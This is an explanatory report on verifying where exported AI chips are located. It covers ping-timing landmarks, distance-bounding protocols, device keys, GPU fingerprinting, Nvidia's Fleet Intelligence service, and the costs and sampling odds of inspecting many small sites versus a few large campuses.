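Even a nearby chip's reply can be slow, because traffic queues at a router or takes a long detour, the chip's server is busy, or the operator deliberately holds the reply back. According to IAPS, the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than from Seoul to Bratislava, which is around nine times as far away. A reply that arrives after 350 milliseconds could have come from up to 52,500 km away at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it doesn't rule out any location on Earth, where no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

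These causes can only add time, so a fast reply shows that a chip is near the landmark. A slow reply rules out few locations. A chip in Shanghai can pass for a slow chip in Kuala Lumpur by waiting before it answers. But it cannot answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds, because even light in a vacuum takes about 25 milliseconds to make the round trip.

If a verifier passed every chip whose declared site lies within the distance limit, an operator could pass the check by delaying every reply, because a slower reply widens the limit. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit instead. If a reply takes longer than a set number of milliseconds, the verifier can't rule out a restricted location, so the chip counts as unverified, though it may still be in a permitted place. To avoid accusing honest owners, IAPS would flag a chip only if suspicious results continued for hours or days.

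A verifier learns even less from a chip that doesn't reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the method works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. It cannot follow chips during shipping or storage, which is when smugglers often divert them. If Megaspeed's missing chips were in warehouses, as Nvidia later reported at least some were, landmarks could not have located them either.

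Delays can only make a reply slower, so the verifier should repeat the measurement and keep the fastest reply. IAPS proposes about 20 pings in a row. Suppose the replies take between 3 and 9 milliseconds, with an average of 5. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the average would put the chip within 750 km and the fastest reply would put it within 450 km. Every reply gives a valid limit, so the verifier can use the smallest one. Averaging wouldn't cancel out the delays, because they all lengthen the measured time.

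Repeating the measurement doesn't remove a delay that occurs every time, such as the time the chip takes to sign the challenge. Each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the limit. The verifier could subtract a typical signing time, but a chip that signed faster than expected would then seem closer than it was. Brands and Chaum avoided this problem in 1993 with what they called distance-bounding protocols. The two sides first exchange single bits quickly, with almost no computation, and the verifier times only this part. The signature comes afterwards and covers the whole exchange.

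Added delay is more dangerous when the verifier estimates the chip's most likely position than when it only limits how far away the chip can be. IAPS cites an experiment by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delays shifted position estimates by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. With distance limits, the same delays would only have enlarged the area where the machine could be, and that area would still have included its true position.

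### Combining several landmarks

On a map, each distance limit is a disc centred on its landmark. The chip must be in the area where all the discs overlap. This method is called constraint-based geolocation, and Gueye and colleagues introduced it in 2004 for finding ordinary internet hosts.

For example, Penang and Singapore are about 600 km apart, and Kuala Lumpur is roughly halfway between them. The table gives invented reply times for a chip in Kuala Lumpur.

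| Landmark | Fastest reply | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penang | 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km |
| Singapore | 4 ms | 400 km | 600 km |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |

At fibre speed, the Penang and Singapore discs overlap in a lens about 200 km wide and 530 km long. The lens is much smaller than either disc, so two distant landmarks on opposite sides of a chip can together narrow down its location. But the disc around the Kuala Lumpur landmark fits inside the lens, so once the verifier has that landmark, the other two are only a safeguard in case it is faulty or an attacker has taken it over.

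The distance to the nearest landmark matters more than the number of landmarks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that timing usually gives a very imprecise location but could be very precise if the landmark were right next to the device. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip can be placed within one kilometre of a landmark only if its reply arrives within 6.7 millionths of a second. A reply over the internet would take far too long, so the landmark would have to be in or beside the data centre and connected by a direct cable.

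Published accuracy figures can be misleading because many describe best guesses of location. IAPS cites a test in Europe that used 80 landmarks and had a median error under 100 km, a similar result in the United States with 450 landmarks, and another method with a median error under 10 km where landmark coverage was excellent. With a median error of 100 km, half of the machines are more than 100 km from where the method puts them. That may be enough to choose which sites to inspect, but an official who wants to show that a chip is outside a country needs a limit on where the chip can be.

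### Tests on rented GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) applied constraint-based geolocation to machines with AI chips. Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs as ordinary customers and checked whether the machines were where the providers said. In the two later tests, they used probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices with registered positions, as landmarks. They used the fibre speed and also checked whether the timings ruled out a set of wrong locations, or decoys.

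| | First test | V100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks with a result | 30 | 167 | 169 |
| Radius of the tightest disc | 3,168 km | 298 km | 79 km |
| Reported distance from the declared site | none given | within 270 km | within 44 km |
| Decoys ruled out | 9 of 10 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

In the first test, the provider said that the machine was in Sofia, Bulgaria. A disc of 3,168 km corresponds to a round trip of about 32 milliseconds, so none of the landmarks got a fast reply. The overlap covered so much of the map that Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia, remained possible. (The paper's text counts 11 decoys, but its table lists only ten.)

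For the later tests, Alpay and Alpay had many more probes contact the machine from outside. The B200 machine ignored ordinary pings, so the probes timed a connection to an open port. The closest one got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km disc. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the radius would be almost 120 km.

As a limit, 79 km is safer to use than the headline figure of 44 km. A disc with a radius of 79 km contains points more than 44 km from the declared site, wherever the site is, so that disc alone cannot set a 44 km limit. Either the other discs reduce the area or 44 km is the distance to a best guess, and the paper does not explain which.

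The V100 and B200 tests used almost the same number of probes, but the tightest disc was nearly four times as wide for the V100. Alpay and Alpay attribute this to the density of nearby probes. The B200 was in a region with many probes, while the V100's nearest reliable probe was further away. Adding a hundred probes in Europe would therefore do little to narrow the disc for a chip in Malaysia.

These results are good enough for some borders but not others. Showing that a chip in Kuala Lumpur is not in China requires a reply within 12.7 milliseconds. Replies as fast as those from the V100 and B200 would easily meet that limit, but the first test's 32 milliseconds would be too slow. Even the B200's 0.79 milliseconds would be slightly too slow to tell Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

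One of the 169 B200 probes reported a reply in under a millisecond even though its registered position was far from the machine. No signal could travel that far so quickly, so Alpay and Alpay concluded that the position was wrong, and they discarded the probe because it contradicted the other 168. Errors like this are serious because the method keeps the smallest limits, so a limit that is falsely small gets the most weight. A verifier therefore has to check where its landmarks are before using them to locate a chip.

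The tests are good evidence that timing can locate a data-centre machine to within a few hundred kilometres, and sometimes much more precisely, but they did not cover the whole scheme. They included only three machines, and the providers apparently did nothing to interfere. The probes also timed whichever computer answered at the network address, without a signed reply from the GPU.

### Checking 2,269 proxy servers

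The best large-scale evidence comes from ordinary servers. Proxy companies let customers send their internet traffic through a server in another country, so that the customers appear to be in that country. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (2018), Weinberg and colleagues used ping times and other network information to check the locations of 2,269 of these servers. They belonged to seven companies that advertised locations in 222 countries and territories.

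A third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Many were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as the Czech Republic, Germany and the Netherlands. Collecting the data took a full day for each of the larger companies, partly because pinging a server from too many landmarks at once can look like an attack.

The study shows that timing can expose many false claims without the operators' help. If a server answers a landmark in Germany within 2 milliseconds, it can't be in Africa, even if the company advertises it there. But the companies probably weren't expecting a timing test. If they had delayed their replies, many of the servers in the first group would have moved into the second, where timing can't show whether the company's claim is true. A chip smuggler who knows about the checks has a strong reason to delay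 replies, which is why the hard time limit is so important for AI chips.

### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

A full check, in which the chip signs its reply, exists at least as a prototype. Transformer reports that it was successfully demonstrated on Nvidia H100 chips, using landmarks on Google's cloud service. This suggests a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them. However, IAPS advises against hosting landmarks in data centres that send traffic over a private backbone network, as the large cloud companies do, because this routing can add delay.

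Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the bill, also mentions working H100 prototypes and says the method locates a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That is close to the B200 result, but the page gives no test data. None of the three accounts reports how many chips were involved, how far they were from the landmarks, how long signing took or how often an honest chip failed. The demonstration is evidence that H100s can take part in such a check, but it provides little evidence of the check's accuracy.

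In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. In the report, republished by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), an Nvidia official compares the software's accuracy to that of other internet-based services, which could mean the right city or only the right country. Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately but not released it. In its own announcement, Nvidia described an optional monitoring service that customers would install themselves, and stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware.

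The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A small open-source program on each server sends data about the chips to Nvidia. According to Nvidia, the service can cryptographically verify chips from the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. It therefore could not authenticate any of the hypothetical operator's 400,000 H200s, even though the prototype suggests that Hopper chips can be authenticated.

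On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips (neoclouds) to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Nvidia says customers can use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud companies must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

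Nvidia has not explained how the released version verifies location. Neither its May announcement nor its *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* mentions a timing check. According to the guide, a newly added machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer places it in a "compute zone", such as a data centre, state or country. A location entered this way is only the customer's claim. Nvidia may also run a timing check that it has not documented, but it has published no error rates, landmark positions or results from tests with a dishonest operator. Outside researchers can read the program that runs on customers' servers, but if Nvidia calculates the locations on its own servers, they would have to trust the results.

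## How does the verifier know which chip answered?

A landmark measures the distance to whatever device answers it. If an old desktop computer in Kuala Lumpur replies within a millisecond, the verifier learns only where that computer is. To locate an AI chip, the verifier has to know that the chip itself produced the reply, and which chip it was.

Labels are poor evidence of which chip answered. Avellar and Grunewald recount that, in the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege the smugglers put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to keep inspectors from noticing that the real ones had gone to China. A serial number that a server sends over a network is even easier to copy, because no physical label has to be made.

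### A key inside the chip

Most schemes rely on a device key. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, which is meant never to leave the chip, and a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The manufacturer also signs the public key, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer can confirm that a signature came from a particular chip.

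Attestation uses such a key to sign a statement about the chip's identity or the software it runs. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation service covers the state of a chip's firmware and its security mode, but not its location. A location check therefore also needs the landmark's timed challenge.

The scheme depends on the key staying secret, as IAPS acknowledges. Suppose someone copies the key of a chip registered in Kuala Lumpur and then ships the chip to Shenzhen. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur that holds the copy can sign every challenge within the time limit. The signature is valid and the answer comes from the registered site, so the verifier's records look the same as they would for an honest owner. The chip itself would reveal the fraud only if it answered a landmark from Shenzhen, and its new owner has no reason to allow that.

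Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access and laboratory equipment might extract a chip's key. They cite a 2025 white paper to show that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing technology to resist advanced physical attacks. Since every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for each one, which could make the method too expensive for a large shipment even if it works in a laboratory.

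Timing locates the key rather than the processors that do the AI work, so it also matters where the key is stored. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a trusted platform module or something similar. These modules are often small separate chips on a server's motherboard. If a module could keep signing without the GPU, an operator could leave the module in Malaysia and send the GPU elsewhere. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this by putting the key in the same package as the GPU, along with a 5G radio and a switch that can halt the GPU. They have only simulated the design so far, and they assume nobody can tamper with the package.

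### What a relay can and can't do

Suppose instead that nobody has copied the key. The chip is in Hainan, and the operator has put a relay in Kuala Lumpur that forwards each challenge to the chip and passes the signed answer back. The signature is valid, but the round trip from the relay to Hainan takes at least 12.7 milliseconds, however fast the relay is. If the verifier requires an answer within, say, 5 milliseconds, the chip fails the check.

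A loose time limit lets the operator relay the verifier's challenge to a chip elsewhere. The verifier has to allow for slow but honest replies, so an operator that can reply quickly has spare time for the detour. Each spare millisecond lets it use a chip about 100 km further away by fibre.

Rajaraman and colleagues simulated this for a chip 300 metres from a 5G base station. They set the time limit so that one honest reply in a thousand would fail, then added relays of different lengths and ran 20,000 checks at each. On ordinary 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the limit was 39 milliseconds, mainly because a device must wait its turn to transmit. With settings meant for low delay, the gap was 2.6 milliseconds.

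| One-way length of the relay | Replies rejected, ordinary 5G | Replies rejected, low-delay 5G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

The simulated base station served one chip and had no other traffic. A real one at a data centre might serve thousands of chips, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how well the timing would work with that many.

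### Helpers near the landmark

Brands and Chaum designed their distance-bounding protocols in 1993 for problems like making a door open only for someone standing next to it. In an attack cryptographers call mafia fraud, a thief at the door relays the door's challenges to an accomplice across town, who passes them to an honest cardholder's card.

In the protocol, the card first chooses secret random bits and commits to them by sending them in a sealed form that it can't change later. The door then sends random bits one at a time, and the card immediately answers each with a bit that combines the door's bit with the card's next secret bit. Afterwards, the card unseals its secret bits and signs the whole exchange. The thief has no time to consult the card before each answer is due and has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing all of 20 bits correctly is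 about one in a million.

This doesn't work if the cardholder is helping the person at the door. Brands and Chaum left this case open, and *Distance-bounding proof of knowledge protocols to avoid terrorist fraud attacks* (Bussard and Bagga, 2004) addresses it. The cardholder can tell the accomplice the secret bits in advance. The accomplice then answers the fast part correctly, and the cardholder signs afterwards from across town, without handing over the private key.

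A verifier checking AI chips has to assume that the operator may be helping to fake a chip's location, for example by making a smuggled chip appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. The check therefore depends on keeping the secret bits used in the timed answers away from the operator. If the chip's own circuits choose those bits and never reveal them early, the operator can't answer for the chip any better than an outsider could. But if ordinary server software chooses the bits and the chip only signs the result, the operator can run that software on any computer near the landmark while the chip is somewhere else. Moving the slow signature out of the timed part of the check is therefore safe only if the fast answers also come from inside the chip.

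Bussard and Bagga address this by extending the protocol so that a cardholder who tells an accomplice enough to pass also gives away the private key. That should deter someone whose key also opens their bank account, but not a smuggler, who would want the accomplice to have the chip's key.

### The impossibility result

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that a device with no key can't prove where it is if several dishonest devices may work together. Whatever protocol the landmarks use, a team of devices at other places can imitate one device at the claimed place, even if the team can't break any encryption.

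For example, a verifier might use landmarks in Penang and Singapore to check a device that claims to be in Kuala Lumpur, 300 km from each. Each landmark sends half of a challenge, and the correct reply depends on both halves. An attacker has placed two machines on the line between the landmarks, one 100 km north of Kuala Lumpur and one 100 km south. Signals travel at 200 km per millisecond, and the calculations take no time.

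| Time | One honest device in Kuala Lumpur | Two machines, neither in Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The landmarks send their halves | The landmarks send their halves |
| 1.0 ms | Both halves are on their way | Each machine receives the nearer landmark's half and forwards a copy |
| 1.5 ms | The device has both halves and replies | The copies are on their way |
| 2.0 ms | The replies are on their way | Each machine has both halves and replies to the nearer landmark |
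| 3.0 ms | Both landmarks receive the reply | Both landmarks receive the reply |

Sharing what they receive takes the machines half a millisecond, which they make up by being closer to the landmarks. The general proof puts one machine between each landmark and the claimed place, all at the same distance from that place, so the team never needs more machines than landmarks.

Despite this result, timing can still establish that *something* able to give the right answer is near a landmark. Both machines in the example are within 200 km of one, and no team could produce such fast replies from Shenzhen. But in the proof, every machine on the team can work out the answer that the honest device would give, as would happen in practice if an operator copied a chip's key onto other machines.

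An uncopyable key removes that assumption. If only one chip can produce the signature, that chip must take part in every reply, and if it is far away, an attacker can only relay messages to and from it. Chandran and colleagues mention tamper-proof hardware holding a secret as a way around their own result, but they don't pursue it because they wanted position to be the only credential.

Another approach is for the landmarks to broadcast more random data than the dishonest devices can store. *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity*, a 2017 conference paper, says the security proofs for this approach also need a strong restriction on what the attacker can compute. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) calls the storage setting relatively hard to justify in practice. It tries quantum signals instead, because dishonest machines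 have to keep a message and forward it at the same time, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state.

Buhrman and colleagues proved that machines can also defeat any such scheme if they share enough entangled particles beforehand. Entanglement links the particles in a way that lets the machines act together on a signal without copying it. If the machines share none, their chance of cheating successfully in one round of the simplest scheme is at most about 89%, and repeating the round soon makes it very unlikely that they succeed every time.

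*Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data* (2010) gives a secure way to check a device's position, but the device must be able to keep data secret from the attacker. The review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) also lists a securely stored secret among the conditions under which position checks can be secure. AI chips already contain keys, so protecting those keys is the more practical way to meet that condition.

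### One cluster or two hundred sites

The impossibility proof assumes that the dishonest party has machines in several places and a private channel between them. A company whose only cluster is in Malaysia has neither. To make a chip appear to be in Poland, it would have to rent space there, install a machine and arrange a fast connection, and each step leaves records. IAPS estimates that leasing one strand of dark fibre between Gdansk and Kaliningrad would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

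The hypothetical operator with 200 inference sites already has all of this: servers near the landmarks in many countries, permission to run them and fast links between them. Its sites exchange data all day for ordinary business, so a little extra traffic would attract no attention. IAPS quotes a 2013 study in which Gondree and Peterson warn that location checks based on delay assume remote sites have no private network much better than the internet. That assumption is probably false for a large operator.

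Suppose this operator has moved 500 of its 1,000 chips out of its Malaysian site. If it has copied their keys, a single server left at the site could answer for all 500 missing chips, and every check would pass. If the keys can't be copied, the 500 remaining chips and the chips at the other 199 sites can answer only for themselves. The operator could relay the challenges to the missing chips, but the replies would be late. The operator's other sites therefore help it impersonate a chip only if the keys can be copied.

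### Recognising a chip by its flaws

If keys may leak, the verifier could instead identify a chip by small, unintended differences between it and other chips of the same design. These differences exist because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, and software can measure some of them. These measurements are called a fingerprint.

Tee and Happel's method makes the many small processors in a GPU race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The order in which they reach the counter differs from chip to chip, and this order serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which part of each processor competes and how long it waits, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. Later, a landmark would send one of these seeds as its challenge and compare the answer with the record. The operator must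 not have seen the seed before, for the same reason that the random number in a signed check must be new.

The test used 24 Nvidia H200s, all rented through a cloud marketplace, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the record, and the other two were matched against the records. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. Because all the chips were the same model, this is evidence that the method can distinguish individual chips, not just product lines.

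The test was small. At 98.5% accuracy, one round of checks on the hypothetical operator's 400,000 H200s would produce 6,000 errors. The test also involved picking the closest match from 24 chips, whereas a verifier who has challenged a particular chip needs to decide whether the answer is close enough to that chip's record. Tee and Happel report no error rates for that decision. They say they still need to find out whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, and whether an attacker could calculate a chip's answer without having the chip.

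Recording the fingerprints would take time, too. One run lasts about 2.9 seconds. If the verifier used a new seed every day for five years and the manufacturer recorded eight runs per seed, measuring each chip before sale would take nearly 12 hours. Using a new seed every hour would raise that to almost 12 days.

Alpay and Alpay measured how long each processor on a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The pattern was very stable on an RTX 5090 that ran at full load for six hours. In their identity test, they classified 358 measurements, each from a single processor, with 100% accuracy. But all the processors were on two GPUs, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of processors and amounts of cache. Alpay and Alpay did not test whether they could distinguish two chips of the same model, and rely on earlier research for that.

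The memory measurements seem more useful for checking what kind of chip a customer has rented. They showed no division in a V100's memory system, two partitions in an H200's and two linked dies in a B200. A provider that charged for a B200 and supplied a V100 would have trouble hiding the substitution. The measurements covered only one chip of each model, so they don't show how much the pattern varies between chips of the same model.

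### Do fingerprints defeat relays?

Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that network timing alone is vulnerable to relays. They claim that the fingerprint "closes that gap" because a machine standing in for the chip would have the wrong memory pattern. They did not test this claim with a relay, and their measurements don't support it.

The B200 machine answered the fastest network probe in 0.79 milliseconds. Taking a snapshot of the GPU's memory pattern was a separate step that took about 2.5 seconds. An ordinary server at the declared site could have answered the probe while a GPU in another country produced the pattern. Putting both results into one signed or hashed record would show that nobody altered them afterwards, but not that they came from the same machine.

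Tee and Happel propose timing the fingerprint itself. The landmark would send a seed and measure how long the fingerprint takes to come back, so a relay would add to the total. But the calculation takes 2.9 seconds, far longer than the 12.7 milliseconds a signal needs to reach Hainan and return. An operator who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the delay of a direct fibre link to Hainan. Tee and Happel warn about faster code and overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed), but they do not report how much the running time varied between honest runs.

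Combining a fast signature with a slow fingerprint doesn't solve the problem if the key has leaked. A computer in Kuala Lumpur with the copied key could give the fast answer, and the real chip in Hainan could send the fingerprint a few seconds later. To rule this out, the fast answer would have to depend on the chip's physical quirks in a way that the chip couldn't work out beforehand and pass to a helper, and neither paper has a fingerprint like that.

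Fingerprints would still make smuggling harder. If the verifier checks only a key, a smuggler can copy the key, sell the chip and never deal with the buyer again. If the verifier also asks for fingerprints at unpredictable times, the buyer has to keep the chip connected and interrupt its work for each challenge, for as long as the checks continue. A replica server with a copied sticker, or a cheap computer with a copied key, would fail the first fingerprint check.

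## Are many small sites harder to check than a few large ones?

Two hundred small sites are far harder to inspect in person than two large campuses. The difference is much smaller when the checks run over a network, because a landmark needs a reply from each chip whichever building the chip is in. The number of sites matters again when a check fails and someone has to visit.

### Finding and reaching the sites

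Each of the hypothetical operator's training campuses draws about 145 megawatts. Satellites can photograph a campus of that size, and the local power company knows about it, so the operator could hardly keep it secret. An inference site draws about 1.5 megawatts and may take up one floor of a building full of other companies' servers. A satellite photo of that building would not show whether the operator's chips were inside.

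Power supply also gives a rough check on what an operator declares. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even an inspector with no list of serial numbers can notice that a building is too small for the chips supposedly sent there. For example, 50,000 H200s in servers need more than 60 megawatts, so a warehouse with a five-megawatt supply can't be running them. But if 20 chips disappeared from a site of 1,000, its power use would fall by only 2%, which is probably less than the difference between a busy hour and a quiet one.

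Inspectors can visit only the places they know about. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of nuclear facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. For AI chips, this would mean comparing declared sites with sales, customs and electricity records. Those records are more likely to reveal an undeclared data-centre campus than an undeclared room of servers.

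Travel accounts for most of the extra time needed to inspect many small sites. Suppose an inspector spends one minute on each server and two days travelling to and from each site. Both numbers are guesses. The operator has 25,000 servers at its campuses and another 25,000 at its inference sites, so counting each group takes about 52 eight-hour days. Travel adds four days for the two campuses and 400 for the 200 inference sites. The totals are 56 inspector-days for the campuses and 452 for the inference sites.

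Real inference sites may also have many owners. A chip can pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors but describe a much larger, more scattered network of resellers. Under current American rules, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips, though they can't ignore warning signs. A company buying 100,000 chips will probably deal with Nvidia or a large server builder, while the records of a 1,000-chip order may go no further than a small reseller.

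The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to follow such trails. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think it would still be short of resources. They suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors to do some of the inspections, but no accreditation system exists yet.

### Visiting a sample of sites

A verifier with too few inspectors to go everywhere would visit a sample of sites. In two visits to the operator's campuses, inspectors would reach the buildings that hold all 200,000 training chips, while in two visits to inference sites they would reach 2,000 of the 200,000 inference chips, or 1%.

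Suppose the operator has emptied four of its 200 inference sites, so that 4,000 chips are missing, and an inspector visits 20 sites at random. The chance that all four empty sites are among the 180 that the inspector doesn't visit is

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 ≈ 0.65

The inspector therefore has about a 35% chance of finding at least one empty site. Raising the chance to 95% would require visiting 105 sites, more than half of the total. An inspector who visited 20 new sites every three months would have an 87% chance after a year and 80 visits, if the same four sites stayed empty.

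If the 4,000 missing chips came from the campuses instead, two visits would be enough for the same result. The inspector would pick 50 serial numbers at random at each campus and ask to see those chips. Since 2% of the chips are missing, the chance that all 100 are present is 0.98^100, or 13%, so the inspector has an 87% chance of finding at least one missing.

The small sites are harder to check here only because the missing chips are concentrated in a few of them. If the operator had taken 20 chips from every inference site, an inspector who picked any two sites and checked 50 random chips at each would again have an 87% chance of noticing that some were missing. A verifier should therefore expect a careful smuggler to empty a few sites and leave the others complete.

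All these figures assume that the operator can't predict the visits. With enough notice, it could replace a small site's missing chips before inspectors arrived. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), Huang dismissed reports of smuggling in 2025 partly because one Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's 72-chip rack, weighs nearly two tonnes. But 1,000 chips in such racks would weigh less than 28 tonnes, which one or two lorries could carry. Replacing 50,000 missing chips at a campus would take about 50 times as many lorries.

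### Asking for chips instead of visiting sites

Avellar and Grunewald suggest avoiding most of the travel through what they call random return requests. The regulator picks serial numbers at random from a chip registry. The owner then has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check the chips and return them.

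Sampling chips rather than buildings removes the advantage of having many sites. If 4,000 of the 200,000 inference chips are missing, 100 requests have an 87% chance of including at least one missing chip, and 149 requests have a 95% chance. These odds are the same whether the missing chips came from four sites or from all 200.

Sending a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, the operator already replaces about 900 of its inference chips a year, so a single round of 150 requests would add about a sixth to that work. Weekly rounds of 150 would add far more, at 7,800 removals a year. The regulator could lend spare chips to fill the gaps.

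Mail-in inspections are weaker near a restricted border, since an operator might be able to bring a chip back from a neighbouring country within two days. Staff must also recognise replicas and chips with swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, but the CSET study that Feldgoise discusses with Tavenner lists it among the methods that aren't secure enough. No regulator yet uses mail-in inspections to enforce export controls, so there is no practical experience to settle the disagreement.

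### Landmarks and borders

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware for ping-based location verification would cost under $1 million and that running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The range comes from an IAPS estimate, which Transformer also reports, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each.

Giving every site its own landmark would cost $50,000 a year for the operator's two campuses, or 25 cents per chip, and $5 million a year for the 200 inference sites, or $25 per chip. But nearby sites can share a landmark. If a chip said to be in Singapore answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 12.7 milliseconds, it can't be in China. If the 200 sites were in 40 metropolitan areas, 40 landmarks would cost $1 million a year, or $5 per chip. Other operators in those cities could use them too.

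Landmarks are harder to share between sites near borders. For example, a landmark in Gdansk has to be very close to the chips to rule out that they are in Kaliningrad. An operator with 200 sites is more likely than an operator with two to have some near a border. At a campus in Gdansk with 100,000 chips, the verifier could put a landmark on site and spread its cost over all of them. For a room with 16 chips, sending an inspector occasionally might be cheaper. Each additional landmark also has to be protected, because anyone who controls it can falsify its timings.

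Internet pings don't work at offline sites. A training campus can work offline because its chips mainly communicate with each other, and a developer worried about theft might prefer that. Two inspectors could cover the operator's two campuses. An inference site that serves the public has to be online, but a bank or defence ministry can run a model on an isolated network. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund) recommends periodic on-site audits for these isolated sites. Small offline sites are the most expensive to check because an inspector may have to travel to one to inspect just eight chips.

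### Two hundred false alarms a day

A slow reply will sometimes cause a landmark to flag a chip that is where the operator says it is. If the verifier checks each of the operator's 200,000 inference chips once a day and 0.1% of the checks wrongly flag a chip, it will get 200 false alarms a day.

If errors are independent, an honest chip has a one-in-a-million chance of failing twice, so repeating failed checks can remove nearly all false alarms. The table also shows what happens if half of the false alarms come from faults that last all day, such as a damaged cable.

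| Failed checks before a chip is flagged | False alarms per day, independent errors | False alarms per day, half from lasting faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.2 | about 100 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | about 100 |

Requiring three failures leaves about one false alarm every 14 years if errors are independent, but when faults are lasting, a third check on the same day does almost nothing to reduce false alarms. The verifier would do better to wait a few days or use a second landmark that reaches the site by another route. A chip that is actually in Shenzhen will keep failing, so waiting only delays its detection.

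Faults can also affect many chips at once. A cable problem might slow replies from all 1,000 chips at a site. If every false alarm came from problems like this, an average of 200 a day would mean 1,000 flags from one site about every five days. A verifier would quickly recognise the pattern, but it might see the same flags if the site's chips had been removed. It could not use pings to tell the two cases apart until the cable was working again.

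Two hundred independent false alarms among the inference chips would be spread over about 127 sites on an average day. The training chips would produce the same number of false alarms, but all at two sites, where a resident inspector could check them.

The verifier could instead count failures by site. An honest inference site would average one false alarm a day, and if errors are independent, one of the 200 sites would have ten or more in a day only about once a century. An empty site would produce 1,000 failures. A threshold of ten would catch a smuggler who emptied a site, but not one who took five chips from each. Return requests would work well against the second smuggler.

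### Pings or inspections?

The CSET study, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, considers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, pings and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and pings met the study's four criteria, so the researchers compared the cost of these two.

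CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios and calculated how many diverted chips each method should detect and what it would cost. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

The result fits the arithmetic for the hypothetical operator, whose inference sites could be checked daily for $1 million to $5 million a year. But it comes from a model, and if the model overestimates how often pings catch a dishonest operator, the mistake could affect all ten million scenarios. Alpay and Alpay's tests can't rule this out, because they included no operator trying to cheat. Feldgoise himself says that pings have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

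Pings also provide no information about a chip in a crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older solution, in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. Doing this for millions of chips would be expensive.

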